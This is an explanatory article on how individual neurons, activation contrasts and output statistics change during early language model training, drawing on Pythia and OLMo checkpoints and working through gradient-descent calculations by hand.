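# How individual neurons and activations change during early language model training

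## Neurons, activations, checkpoints and contrasts

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. The weights start out random, and training changes them slightly at each of many thousands of steps. Early training is roughly the first few percent of those steps. During this period, the model's neurons, its smallest working units, begin to respond differently to different words, languages and grammatical forms.

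Most researchers who study the insides of language models look only at finished ones. Naomi Saphra, who studies training at Harvard, objected in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that a structure in a finished model may be a leftover from early training that no longer matters. She argued that if a structure produces some ability, the two should appear at about the same time. Checking this requires checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at given training steps. Companies rarely release them, so most of the evidence comes from a few open models, above all Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI published in 2023.

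### From text to prediction

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. At every position in a training text, the model gives each of these tokens a probability of coming next. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, its loss is ln 50,000, or about 10.8. If it gives the right token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69. Each training step averages the loss over a large batch of text and adjusts every weight slightly to lower that average.

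For each token position, the model holds a vector called the hidden state, which has 512 entries in the smallest Pythia model (70 million weights) and 5,120 in the largest (12 billion). The hidden state starts as the token's own vector, and each layer then adds to it. The smallest model has 6 layers and the largest has 36. Every layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions by assigning a weight to the current position and each earlier one, then adding the weighted sum of vectors computed from them. The MLP works on one position at a time. In *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), the attention heads and the MLP take the same hidden state as input. In many other models, the MLP takes the hidden state after attention has added to it.

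The last step is the readout, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) writes the score of token v as h · w_v, where h is the last hidden state and w_v is the token's row. A standard function then turns the scores into probabilities. The readout starts out random, like everything else, so a change in the model's predictions can come from the hidden state, the readout, or both.

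### What a neuron is

An MLP block computes

y = W_out f(W_in x)

where x is the hidden state (rescaled to a standard size), W_in and W_out are weight matrices, and f is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. Pythia's MLP blocks have four times as many neurons as the hidden state has entries, so the 70-million-weight model has 2,048 neurons in each layer and 12,288 altogether.

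Take neuron i. Its input weights are row i of W_in, which we can write as r_i. Multiplying this row by x gives a single number, the pre-activation z_i = r_i · x. Applying f gives the activation a_i = f(z_i). The neuron's output weights are column i of W_out, written c_i, and the whole block is just the sum over its neurons:

y = a_1 c_1 + a_2 c_2 + … + a_n c_n

A neuron is thus one row together with one column. The row determines which hidden states make the neuron active, and the column determines what an active neuron adds to the hidden state. Training changes both, but it can change one without much changing the other. (The formula omits the constants that Pythia adds to each pre-activation and to the block's output.) Many newer models, including OLMo 2 and Llama, use a gated block, in which each neuron has a second row of input weights that computes a number to multiply the activation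 by. The row used before the nonlinear function still determines which hidden states make the neuron active.

The choice of f affects how a neuron treats negative pre-activations. The older function ReLU returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise, so a neuron with a negative pre-activation adds nothing to the hidden state, and its input weights receive no training signal from that token. Pythia uses GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For large positive z this is almost the same as ReLU: a pre-activation of 2 becomes 1.95. But −0.5 becomes −0.15, and −1 becomes −0.16. The output gets close to zero only when z is far below zero, so −3 becomes −0.004. Mildly negative pre-activations therefore still affect the hidden state, and training can still adjust the neuron there. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations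 Differentiate Syntax*, point out that many studies of neurons have nonetheless looked mainly at large positive values, a habit left over from ReLU.

### Measuring a contrast

To claim that a neuron responds differently to German and English, one needs a number. The contrast between two sets of inputs, A and B, is the difference between the neuron's mean activations on them, divided by the pooled standard deviation s:

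contrast = (mean_A − mean_B) / s

s² = [(n_A − 1) s_A² + (n_B − 1) s_B²] / (n_A + n_B − 2)

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of inputs, and s_A and s_B are the standard deviations within each set. Statisticians call this quantity Cohen's d.

Suppose an invented neuron has these activations on five German and five English tokens:

| Set | Activations | Mean | Sum of squared deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
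| German | 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| English | −0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.14 |

The means differ by 0.4. The squared deviations add up to 0.32, and dividing by 5 + 5 − 2 = 8 gives a pooled variance of 0.04 and a pooled standard deviation of 0.2. The contrast is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2.0, so the mean activation on German tokens is two pooled standard deviations above the mean on English tokens.

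Dividing makes it possible to compare step 64 with step 64,000 even though activations can grow during training. If all ten values became ten times larger, the neuron would separate the two languages no better than before. The difference in means would rise from 0.4 to 4.0, but the contrast would stay at 2.0.

Ten tokens are far too few in practice. If a neuron had no preference and its activations followed a normal distribution, five tokens on each side would still produce a contrast above 2.0 or below −2.0 about 1.3% of the time. Among the 12,288 neurons of the smallest Pythia model, that would mean about 160 false discoveries. Searching a whole model for "German neurons" therefore requires large sets of inputs, and fresh text to check the neurons found.

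The meaning of a contrast also depends on the inputs. German and English text differ in vocabulary, spelling, word order and usually subject matter, and a neuron could respond to any of these. The sentences in a minimal pair are much more closely matched, differing only in the grammatical point under test, as in "The keys to the cabinet are old" and "The keys to the cabinet is old". The BLiMP benchmark, one of two that Kong and colleagues use, has 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs. A model passes an item when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher total probability. This scoring tests the model's output, but closely matched sentences are also useful for studying neurons. For grammatical number, sentences that differ only in whether the subject is "key" or "keys" make a cleaner contrast than a set of singular sentences compared with a set of plural ones.

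### Checkpoints and the training clock

Pythia comes in eight sizes, and EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile (a large, mostly English text collection) and once on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. All the models saw their data in the same order. Each training step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and the full run of 143,000 steps covers about 300 billion tokens.

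Each model has 154 public checkpoints, taken at step 0 (the random initialisation), at steps that double from 1 to 512, and at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Biderman and colleagues report that they added the checkpoints up to step 512 when they retrained the whole suite to fix small inconsistencies in its settings.

The early steps coincide with warm-up, when the learning rate, which scales each weight change, rises to its maximum. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) describes the usual linear form, in which the rate starts at zero and increases by the same amount at each step for a fixed number of steps. In Pythia, warm-up takes 1,430 steps, and the rate then slowly declines to a tenth of its maximum.

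| Step | Tokens seen | Share of training | Learning rate, as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 134 million | 0.04% | 4% |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 0.36% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 2.10 billion | 0.70% | 70% |
| 1,430 (end of warm-up) | 3.00 billion | 1.00% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 4.19 billion | 1.40% | just under 100% |
| 25,000 | 52.4 billion | 17.5% | about 94% |

The learning rates of the first 512 steps add up to only about 92 steps at the full rate. The maximum rate also varies with model size, from 0.001 in the smallest model to 0.00012 in the largest, so by step 1,000 every Pythia model has trained on the same amount of text, but their weights have not changed by the same amount. A change that a study places "within the first 25,000 steps" may have taken a sixth of the run, which extends well beyond early training.

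The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can date an event. There are no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so the end of warm-up falls in a gap. A pattern that is absent at step 512 and present at step 1,000 may have appeared anywhere in the billion tokens between them. Some methods cannot be used on this period at all. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) measures how well a model's recent weight changes predict its next ones, which requires a run of evenly spaced checkpoints after warm-up. Its Pythia measurements begin at step 7,000, nearly 5% of the way through training.

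A different random seed gives a model different initial weights, so neuron 300 in one run has no particular relation to neuron 300 in another. The 2023 Pythia suite has only one run per model and dataset, because Biderman and colleagues estimated that 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars. Findings about a single Pythia neuron therefore primarily describe one run.

OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), is the second main source. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), a study of how training compresses information, uses it because few other models come with a full set of checkpoints. For the one-billion-weight version, AI2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* provides a separate run that starts from the official random initialization. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses all 37 of its checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps from 0 to 36,000,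 or about 76 billion tokens. An OLMo step covers about as many tokens as a Pythia step, so the two sets are easy to line up. They also complement each other. Pythia has ten checkpoints between step 0 and step 1,000, where this OLMo set has none, while the OLMo set covers the first few percent of a much longer run in far more detail.

### Inspection, probes and ablation

The simplest way to study a neuron is inspection, which means listing the texts on which its activation is highest or computing its contrast for some pair of inputs. This requires no intervention on the model. Inspection shows what correlates with the neuron's activity, but it can be badly misleading about whether the model's predictions depend on the neuron.

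A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations, usually many at once. He et al. fit one to the hidden states of Pythia-6.9B at each of 32 checkpoints to predict whether the subject of a prompt was singular or plural. High accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries can separate the two cases, but not that the model uses this information. A flexible enough classifier may also find patterns that mean little. They therefore trained other probes on the prompt's tokens alone, on random vectors and on shuffled labels. They also ran the probe at step 0, because even random weights preserve some information about the input. This last comparison matters most for work on early training, because without it researchers cannot tell what training added.

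Ablation replaces a unit's activation with zero or with its average and measures what gets worse. Almost any damage to a model will hurt it somewhere, so the result needs a comparison. In three recent models, Kong and colleagues took the 1% of neurons in each layer whose pre-activations departed furthest from a bell curve, and set only the negative pre-activations to zero. Accuracy on minimal pairs, which test grammar, dropped sharply. They then did the same to the neurons closest to a bell curve, adding neurons until the model's overall prediction of text had become equally bad. That took between 20% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, depending on the model, yet grammar stayed largely intact. General questions showed the reverse pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, the error rate on them rose by about 4 percentage points after the first ablation and about 11 after the second. This is good evidence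 that the small group matters for grammar in particular, and that negative pre-activations contribute to it.

Even a well-controlled ablation may not show what a neuron does, as Saphra pointed out in the Quanta Magazine interview. If the neuron interacts strongly with the rest of the model, switching it off can cause problems that have little to do with its ordinary role.

### More features than neurons

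Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Our invented neuron has a contrast of 2.0 for German but might be just as active on chemical formulas, and the ten activations in the table would not show it.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles, since two random directions in it typically have a cosine of only about 0.04 in absolute value. As long as few features are present at once, they interfere with each other only slightly. As a result, each neuron takes part in many features.

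A sparse dictionary tries to recover the features from the mixture. It approximates each activation vector a as a constant plus a sum of learned directions:

a ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_m d_m

Each d is a direction, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Fitting the dictionary minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty for using features, so that most f values are zero for any given token. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) fitted a dictionary of 98,304 features to Pythia-160M, whose hidden state has 768 entries, which makes 128 features per entry.

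Features are harder than neurons to follow through training. Row 300 of W_in belongs to the same neuron at step 0 and at step 143,000, however much its weights have changed. But dictionaries fitted separately to two checkpoints list their features in unrelated orders and may not even contain the same features. Crosscoders avoid this problem by fitting a single dictionary to several checkpoints together.

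## What gradient descent does to a neuron in the first steps

A neuron with random weights already responds slightly more to some inputs than to others, by chance. Gradient descent, the rule that moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, enlarges some of these differences. A short calculation shows how, and why the model learns something simpler first.

### The error on each score

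The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: p_v = e^(s_v) / Σ e^(s_u), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss at one position is then

L = −s_target + ln Σ e^(s_u)

and its derivative with respect to the score of token v is

∂L/∂s_v = p_v − y_v

where y_v is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others. Descent goes against the derivative, so each score moves in proportion to the error, y_v − p_v. With 50,000 tokens and near-uniform predictions, the target's error is 0.99998 and every other token's is −0.00002.

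Since the score is h · w_v, one step with learning rate η changes the token's readout row by

Δw_v = η (y_v − p_v) h

Gradient descent moves the target token's row toward the hidden state and all other rows away from it. He and colleagues note that the rows of many tokens therefore drift in shared directions.

### Why token frequencies come first

Each hidden state can be written as h = m + d, where m is the average hidden state and d is the part specific to that position. In a random network with GELU neurons, m is nonzero because GELU's average output is positive even when its inputs are symmetric around zero, so each MLP block adds roughly the same vector at every position.

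Let q_v be the share of the text that token v makes up, and V the size of the vocabulary. Averaged over a large batch, the first update is

average Δw_v = η [ (q_v − 1/V) m + q_v d_v ]

where d_v is the average of d over the positions where v comes next. The first term raises or lowers the score of v by about the same amount in every context, depending only on how common v is. For a token that makes up 4% of the text, q_v − 1/V is about 0.04. For a token that never occurs it is −0.00002, which is two thousand times smaller. The second term depends on context, but a common word follows so many different contexts that their peculiarities largely cancel in d_v. As long as m is long compared with d_v, the model mostly learns unigram statistics.

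The context term is present from the start, so the order depends on the terms' relative sizes. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model with a fixed readout. If the initial predictions are nearly uniform, a single gradient step already changes the hidden features in a semantically biased way. Several measurements summarised in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) show that, during language model training, outputs follow unigram probabilities before those of longer sequences.

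Once the predicted probabilities match the token frequencies, the average error on every token is zero and the first term vanishes, but errors remain within each kind of context. In German text the model still gives "die" too little probability and "the" too much, and in English text it does the reverse. The model can improve further only by making its hidden state differ between German and English text.

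### The two gradients on a neuron

Take a neuron in the last layer and leave out the final normalisation. It adds a_i c_i to the hidden state, where a_i is its activation and c_i its output weights. The direction in which the hidden state should move to lower the loss is

g = Σ (y_v − p_v) w_v

which is the target's readout row minus the probability-weighted average of all rows. By the chain rule, the average updates of the neuron's output and input weights are

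Δc_i = η · average of a_i g

Δr_i = η · average of (g · c_i) f′(z_i) x

where f′ is the slope of the nonlinear function at the pre-activation z_i. The output weights move toward whatever would have helped on the tokens where the neuron was active. The input weights move toward those hidden states x on which more activation would have helped, given what the neuron currently adds. In an earlier layer the formulas are the same, except that g has to come back through all the later layers.

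Now let half of the contexts be German and half English, with average inputs x_G and x_E. After the model has fitted the frequencies, the errors of the two languages are opposite, so if g is G on average in German text, it is −G in English text. Treating the slope f′ as constant, the input update becomes

Δr_i = (η/2) f′ (G · c_i) (x_G − x_E)

The neuron's input weights move along the difference between its German and English inputs, so its activations on the two languages diverge. The sign of the difference in activation depends on G · c_i. The neuron becomes more active on the language whose tokens its random output weights happen to favour.

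### Two updates by hand

A very small model shows both effects. Its vocabulary is a comma, "die", "the" and "qua". In German contexts, the next token is a comma half the time and "die" the other half. In English contexts, it is a comma or "the". "Qua" never occurs.

The single neuron has two inputs: language (+1 for German, −1 for English) and topic (+1 for sport, −1 for music). Topic doesn't affect the next token. Both input weights and the output weight c start at 0.1, and for simplicity f(z) = z. The last hidden state has a shared entry, which is 1 in every context, and a neuron entry, which is c times the neuron's activation. All four readout rows start with a weight of 0 on the shared entry. On the neuron entry, the row for "die" starts at 0.1, the row for "the" at −0.1, and the other two at 0. The learning rate is 4, far higher than in practice, so that two updates are enough.

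Every token starts with a probability of almost exactly 0.25. In German text, the average errors are then +0.25 each for the comma and "die", and −0.25 each for "the" and "qua". In English text, the errors for "die" and "the" are swapped. On the shared entry, the German and English errors cancel for "die" and "the", while the comma's row goes up by 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the row of "qua" goes down by 1.

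For the neuron's entry, g is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.05 in German text and −0.05 in English text. The language weight therefore grows by 4 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.02. The topic weight barely changes, because the updates from sport and music nearly cancel. Repeating the calculation with the new weights gives the last column.

| | Start | After update 1 | After update 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the comma | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
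| Loss | 1.386 | 1.126 | 1.094 |
| Language weight | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.146 |
| Topic weight | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Output weight | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.146 |
| Readout entry for "die" | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Difference in mean activation | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.293 |
| Contrast | 1.41 | 1.70 | 2.07 |

Contrast is defined as earlier, with the four combinations of language and topic as inputs. Nearly all of the fall in loss comes from the frequencies. A model that used only the frequencies could reach a loss of 1.040, and one that also used the language could reach 0.693. After two updates, the neuron has lowered the loss by only about 0.001, although its contrast has risen by almost half. A neuron can therefore become noticeably selective well before its selectivity lowers the loss much.

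The random starting values matter a lot. If the readout entries of "die" and "the" had been swapped, the first update would have reduced the difference in activation from 0.20 to 0.16.

The topic weight also explains why the contrast rose. The input weights turned toward the language axis, whereas equal growth of both weights would have left the contrast at 1.41.

### Why growth starts slowly and then accelerates

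In the example, the difference in activation grew by 0.040 in the first update and 0.053 in the second. If the same rule continues, the contrast reaches about 3.3 after four updates and passes 10 after seven. The growth speeds up because the update of the input weights contains the output weights as a factor, and the update of the output weights contains the activation, which depends on the input weights. While both sets of weights are small, each therefore slows the other's growth.

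Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved this kind of growth exactly for a network with two weight matrices and no nonlinear function, trained on squared error. They split the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, using a singular value decomposition. Each pattern links a group of inputs to a group of outputs and has a strength s. If the network starts from small random weights, the part of the pattern it has learned by time t is

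a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the tiny initial value and τ is a time constant set by the learning rate. This is an S-shaped curve. With s = 1, a₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1, the network has learned half of the pattern at time 3.45. At half that time it has learned only 3%.

In a network with a single weight matrix, there is no second matrix to shrink the gradients, so the error falls by the same proportion in every interval. Progress is therefore fastest at the beginning, and strong and weak patterns take almost equally long to learn. In the two-matrix network, the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s. In the numerical example, a pattern of half the strength reaches its own halfway point at 6.2 instead of 3.45.

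Saxe and colleagues used this to explain why a network learning about living things separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. The broad distinction accounts for more of the data. Something similar should hold for text, though the strength of a distinction depends both on how much it changes the next token and on how often it comes up. German and English differ in almost every word, for example, but German text is rare in a mostly English collection like the Pile.

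The theory also predicts temporary mistakes. In one example, the network's prediction that a salmon can fly first strengthens and then weakens, because the network learns what animals have in common before it learns what distinguishes fish from birds. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore make a response appear early and later disappear, even when the training data doesn't change.

All of this assumes a linear network and squared error. In the worked example the readout also grows, so three factors multiply instead of two and the acceleration is sharper.

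### Condensation

The same equations imply that many neurons should become alike. Near zero, a smooth function such as GELU is almost a straight line, so for small weights the slope f′(z_i) is nearly the same constant for every neuron and every input. In a network with a single output, c_i is a number, and the input update reduces to c_i times a vector that is the same for every neuron, so all neurons in the layer move along one line, some forwards and some backwards.

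*Towards Understanding the Condensation of Neural Networks at Initial Training* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2022) shows why this happens before the weights have grown much. For a given update, a weight vector turns at a rate inversely proportional to its length. A perpendicular update of 0.01 turns a vector of length 0.01 by 45 degrees, but a vector of length 1 by only about half a degree. Small input weights therefore turn toward the common direction first and grow longer afterwards. This alignment, called condensation, makes a wide layer temporarily act like a layer of one or two neurons.

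The number of lines depends on how the activation function behaves at zero. If its slope there is not zero, as with tanh, sigmoid and GELU, Zhou and colleagues prove that the input weights settle on at most two opposite directions, which form one line. If the slope is zero, their proof covers only layers with one-dimensional input. In their experiments, the input weights of 50 neurons gathered on one line with tanh(x), two with x tanh(x), and three with x² tanh(x). They saw the same pattern in a six-layer network with residual connections and in the fully connected layers of an image classifier.

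Condensed neurons would all have the same contrasts, apart from the sign. An early checkpoint could then contain hundreds of apparent German neurons that are really copies of one detector. But unlike in these networks, the output weights of an MLP neuron in a language model form a vector with hundreds of entries, so G · c_i combines several error directions, and neurons with different output weights receive different mixtures. Many neurons should still move toward the strongest direction, but they are unlikely to all fall on a single line.

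The starting size of the weights is just as important. The review *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) says that small initialisation plays a crucial role in condensation under gradient descent, but that the phenomenon is not yet fully understood. With large initial weights, the order can reverse, and networks fit the data before they condense. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) describes this order in two-layer ReLU networks that start with large weights and train with weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights. These networks fit the data quickly and condense only later.

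### From small networks to transformers

*From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (Chen and Luo, 2025) extends the small-initialisation theory to a one-layer transformer that sorts sequences into two classes. When the loss is expanded for tiny weights, the first term that matters is a product of three weight matrices: the value matrix, which determines what an attention head copies from other positions, and the MLP's input and output weights. The query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, do not appear in this term, so they hardly change at first. The other weights align with a single direction, the sum of the token vectors in one class minus the sum in the other. This direction closely resembles x_G − x_E in the derivation above.

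Chen and Luo also proved that the product of the three matrices grows faster than exponentially in this approximation. Starting from 0.001, it reaches at least 0.008 by time 5 and at least 1 by time 9, in their rescaled time. The approximation fails before the growth becomes infinite, and the loss then levels off until the query and key matrices begin to change.

Their two-layer model, which had GELU neurons and residual connections, went through the same stages when trained on Wikipedia text (WikiText). However, it had no layer normalisation, and the proof covers only two-class problems. The result is encouraging evidence that MLP neurons can align early on natural text, but it does not establish that they do so in a model like Pythia.

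Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, took a different route and worked out what the weights themselves should contain. Their transformer has attention but no MLP, represents each token by its own separate coordinate, and learns by plain gradient descent from zero or very small weights. After s steps, the leading terms are:

- Output matrix: sη times a table of bigram statistics. Its entry for tokens i and j is P(i) P(j|i) − P(i)/V, where P(i) is how often i occurs and P(j|i) how often j follows it.
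- Value matrices: about (sη)²/2 times a combination of the bigram table and a table of which words occur earlier in the same text.
- Attention (query-key) matrices: about (sη)⁴/8 times a combination of all these statistics.

When sη is 0.02, these factors are 0.02, 0.0002 and 0.00000002. As in the two-matrix case, the matrices that need others to grow first start much more slowly. In this setup, the output matrix learns bigrams from the first step, without a separate unigram stage, because tokens with separate coordinates have no shared component. The frequency-first order described above depends on overlapping hidden states.

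Bigrams alone carry some grammar and meaning. Multiplying the bigram table by itself groups tokens that tend to follow the same words. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, this groups "they" with "she" and "he". The table of earlier words links "fish" to "pond" and "lake".

For a three-layer model trained on those stories, the predicted and actual weights had a cosine similarity above 0.998 across 100 passes through the data at a small learning rate, although the proof's conditions cover only about the first five steps for this model. With a learning rate ten times higher, the similarity stayed above 0.7 to the end, while the loss fell from 8.00 to 5.35.

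Im and colleagues then tested Pythia-1.4B, which has MLPs, normalisation and ordinary token vectors. They could not compare the weights directly, so they compared which tokens each layer treats as similar. Early in training, the outputs of every layer agreed strongly with the theory, as did the attention weights in every layer except the first. The agreement later weakened, starting in the earlier layers. Leaving out each layer's MLP changed the result little except in the first layer, so they suggested that early MLPs do much the same job as the value matrices. This hypothesis is reasonable, but correlations between whole layers cannot show what individual neurons learn.

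Attention can also change in steps. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) trained a simplified two-layer transformer on artificial text in which each token depends on the previous two. Attention was uniform at first. Then both heads settled on the previous token, and the loss stalled until one of them moved to the token two positions back. A neuron cannot learn to respond differently based on specific earlier words until attention has moved to those words.

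### What real training changes

Standard initial weights are not small in the sense that condensation theory requires. Layer normalisation rescales the input of each MLP so that its entries have a typical size of 1, however small the hidden state was. With 512 entries and input weights of typical size 0.02, a common choice, pre-activations have a standard deviation of about 0.45. GELU's slope is 0.84 at 0.45 and 0.16 at −0.45, so the slope that the theory treats as constant varies fivefold within the ordinary range of pre-activations, and different neurons get different updates from the start.

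Normalisation rescales the whole hidden state before the readout, so the size of a neuron's contribution matters only relative to the rest of that state. If the rest doubles in length, the neuron has about half the influence on the scores and receives about half the gradient.

EleutherAI trained Pythia with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. On the first step, this leaves only the gradient's sign, so every weight with a non-negligible gradient moves by the same amount. In the worked example, the gradient on the topic weight is a thousand times smaller than the gradient on the language weight, but Adam would move both equally far. Over many steps, weights whose gradients keep the same sign from batch to batch move furthest.

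This weakens the argument about slow starts, because a small but consistent gradient no longer means slow learning. The exact curves of Saxe and colleagues therefore do not carry over. The model should still learn token frequencies early, since nearly every batch pushes the comma's row in the same direction. Condensation can also still occur. Zhou and colleagues saw it in experiments with Adam, although their proof assumes plain gradient descent.

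During warm-up, while Pythia's learning rate is still rising, the total distance the weights could travel grows with the square of the step number, so the slow beginning takes even more steps. The end of warm-up does not necessarily trigger the changes that happen near it. When He and colleagues halved the warm-up of a small model, the readout still developed at the same time.

A ReLU neuron gets no gradient from tokens where its pre-activation is negative. A neuron that is active on German and inactive on English therefore learns only from German tokens, and one that is inactive on all text doesn't learn from any of it. GELU mostly avoids this problem, but its slope is negative below about −0.75. If a neuron's pre-activation is −1 and a higher activation would reduce the loss, gradient descent lowers the pre-activation further.

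Even with these corrections, the derivation holds only near the start. It treats g as fixed while one neuron changes, but thousands of neurons respond to the same error. Once some of them have made the model better at telling German from English, G shrinks for all the others, and their contrasts grow more slowly or stop growing. The earlier layers are also changing x, so the difference x_G − x_E that a neuron was turning toward changes too.

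## From word frequencies to grammar in the model's outputs

The gradient calculation predicts that a language model learns how common each token is before it learns much about context. Researchers can check this from the outputs alone by comparing the model's probabilities with counts from real text.

### Unigrams, then bigrams

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained four models on books and Wikipedia articles. Two were transformers. GPT-2 predicts each token from the tokens before it, while BERT, a masked model, fills in hidden tokens using the words on both sides. The other two were LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. At about 200 points in training, Chang and Bergen measured each model's surprisal, −log₂ P(w), on 611 words from a checklist of young children's vocabulary. In all four models, predictions first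 matched unigram frequencies, then moved loosely toward bigram probabilities, and only later reflected more of the context.

Chang and Bergen counted a word as learned once its surprisal had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to the lowest level the model reached. By this standard, frequency alone accounted for 91% to 94% of the variation in when the models learned a word, compared with 1% in children. The standard partly explains why frequency mattered so much for the models. Suppose random guessing gives a surprisal of 15 bits and the model eventually reaches 3 bits, so the halfway point is 9 bits. If a model knows only token frequencies, a word that makes up 1% of the text has a surprisal of 6.6 bits and already counts as learned. A word that makes up 0.01% has a surprisal of 13.3 bits, so the model needs context to reach the halfway point. After controlling for frequency,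 Chang and Bergen still found that GPT-2 learned nouns and function words later than verbs and adjectives.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, gave a more general reason for this order. Write each token as a vector with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else, and join the vectors of a sequence end to end. The average of this long vector over many sequences contains the unigram frequencies. The average product of one entry at one position and another at the next gives a bigram frequency, and longer products give longer n-grams. Belrose and colleagues proved this equivalence between n-gram frequencies and what statisticians call moments. They then expanded the average loss around the average input. Schematically,

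average loss = Σ_k (k-th derivatives of the loss) × (k-th moments) / k!

The factorial divides third-order terms by 6 and fourth-order terms by 24. At the start of training, low-order statistics should therefore account for most of the loss the model can easily remove. This argument motivates the claim but doesn't prove it, because it assumes the higher derivatives start out reasonably small, and training changes them.

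To test the idea on Pythia, Belrose and colleagues generated artificial text from the unigram and bigram counts of the Pile and measured the loss on it throughout training. The loss fell, rose and then fell again. A model that has learned only these frequencies predicts the artificial text about as well as possible. As it moves beyond simple counts and learns real language, it starts to predict phrases that the artificial text doesn't contain, and its loss rises. Later in training, it uses the preceding tokens to detect that the text is scrambled and adjusts its predictions, which Belrose and colleagues attribute to in-context learning.

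Ge and colleagues measured the match with token counts directly in Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

In the unigram version, P(x) is the model's overall probability for token x and Q(x) is the token's actual share of the text. If three tokens make up 50%, 25% and 25% of a text and the model gives each a probability of one third, the divergence is 0.057. The bigram version compares the two distributions after a given token. Ge and colleagues estimated both from 10 million tokens of SlimPajama, a collection of text from many sources.

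Both divergences dropped rapidly to low values early in training, in the small model and the large one. During the same period, the loss approached the entropy of the token distributions, which is the lowest loss a model can reach using those statistics alone. If the models had already been making good use of longer contexts, their loss would have been lower. The low divergences alone don't show that the models had learned only frequencies, because a perfect model would also have a unigram divergence of zero. Its predictions, averaged over all contexts, would match the token frequencies.

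Ge and colleagues conclude that models learn unigram and bigram distributions almost exclusively early in training, before most features begin to form around step 1,000. This is a fair description of the outputs but a less safe one of the neurons, which can become selective before the change is visible in the loss, as in the worked example above.

### Scoring grammar with minimal pairs

A model can get some grammar right from word frequencies alone. After "keys", the word "are" is more common than "is", so a model with perfect bigram statistics gets "The keys are" right. But in "The keys to the cabinet are", the word before the verb is "cabinet", and the same model would choose "is". Sentences with a distracting noun between subject and verb therefore separate grammar from word-pair statistics much better than sentences where the subject and verb are adjacent.

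If a model predicts from left to right, researchers can directly compare the total probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair. The tokens before the verb, where the sentences first differ, are the same in both, so their probabilities cancel out. The comparison then depends only on the probabilities of the verb and the tokens after it.

A masked model has no left-to-right probability. The usual substitute is to hide each token in turn, record the log probability the model gives it based on all the others, and add these up:

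PLL(x) = Σ_i ln P(x_i | all other tokens of x)

PLL stands for pseudo-log-likelihood. If a model gives "These patients do respect themselves" an average of −0.8 per token and "These patients do respect himself" −6.0, it passes the item because the grammatical sentence scores higher. Random guessing passes half of all items under either method.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used a narrower version for subject–verb agreement. They kept only items whose right and wrong versions differ by a single token, gave the model the text before that token, and compared the probabilities of the right and wrong continuations. This removes the influence of later words.

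Bayazit and colleagues found that Pythia-1B's accuracy rose mainly very early in training. It was near 50% at 128 million tokens (step 64, or 0.04% of training) and above 90% at 4 billion (step 2,000, or 1.4%), and it then stayed stable to the end of the run. The curve also had a smaller bend at 1 billion tokens, around step 512, which they take as a hint that the model learned agreement with irregular plurals before agreement across a distracting clause. One would expect this order if bigram statistics helped with the easier items, although Bayazit and colleagues did not test that explanation.

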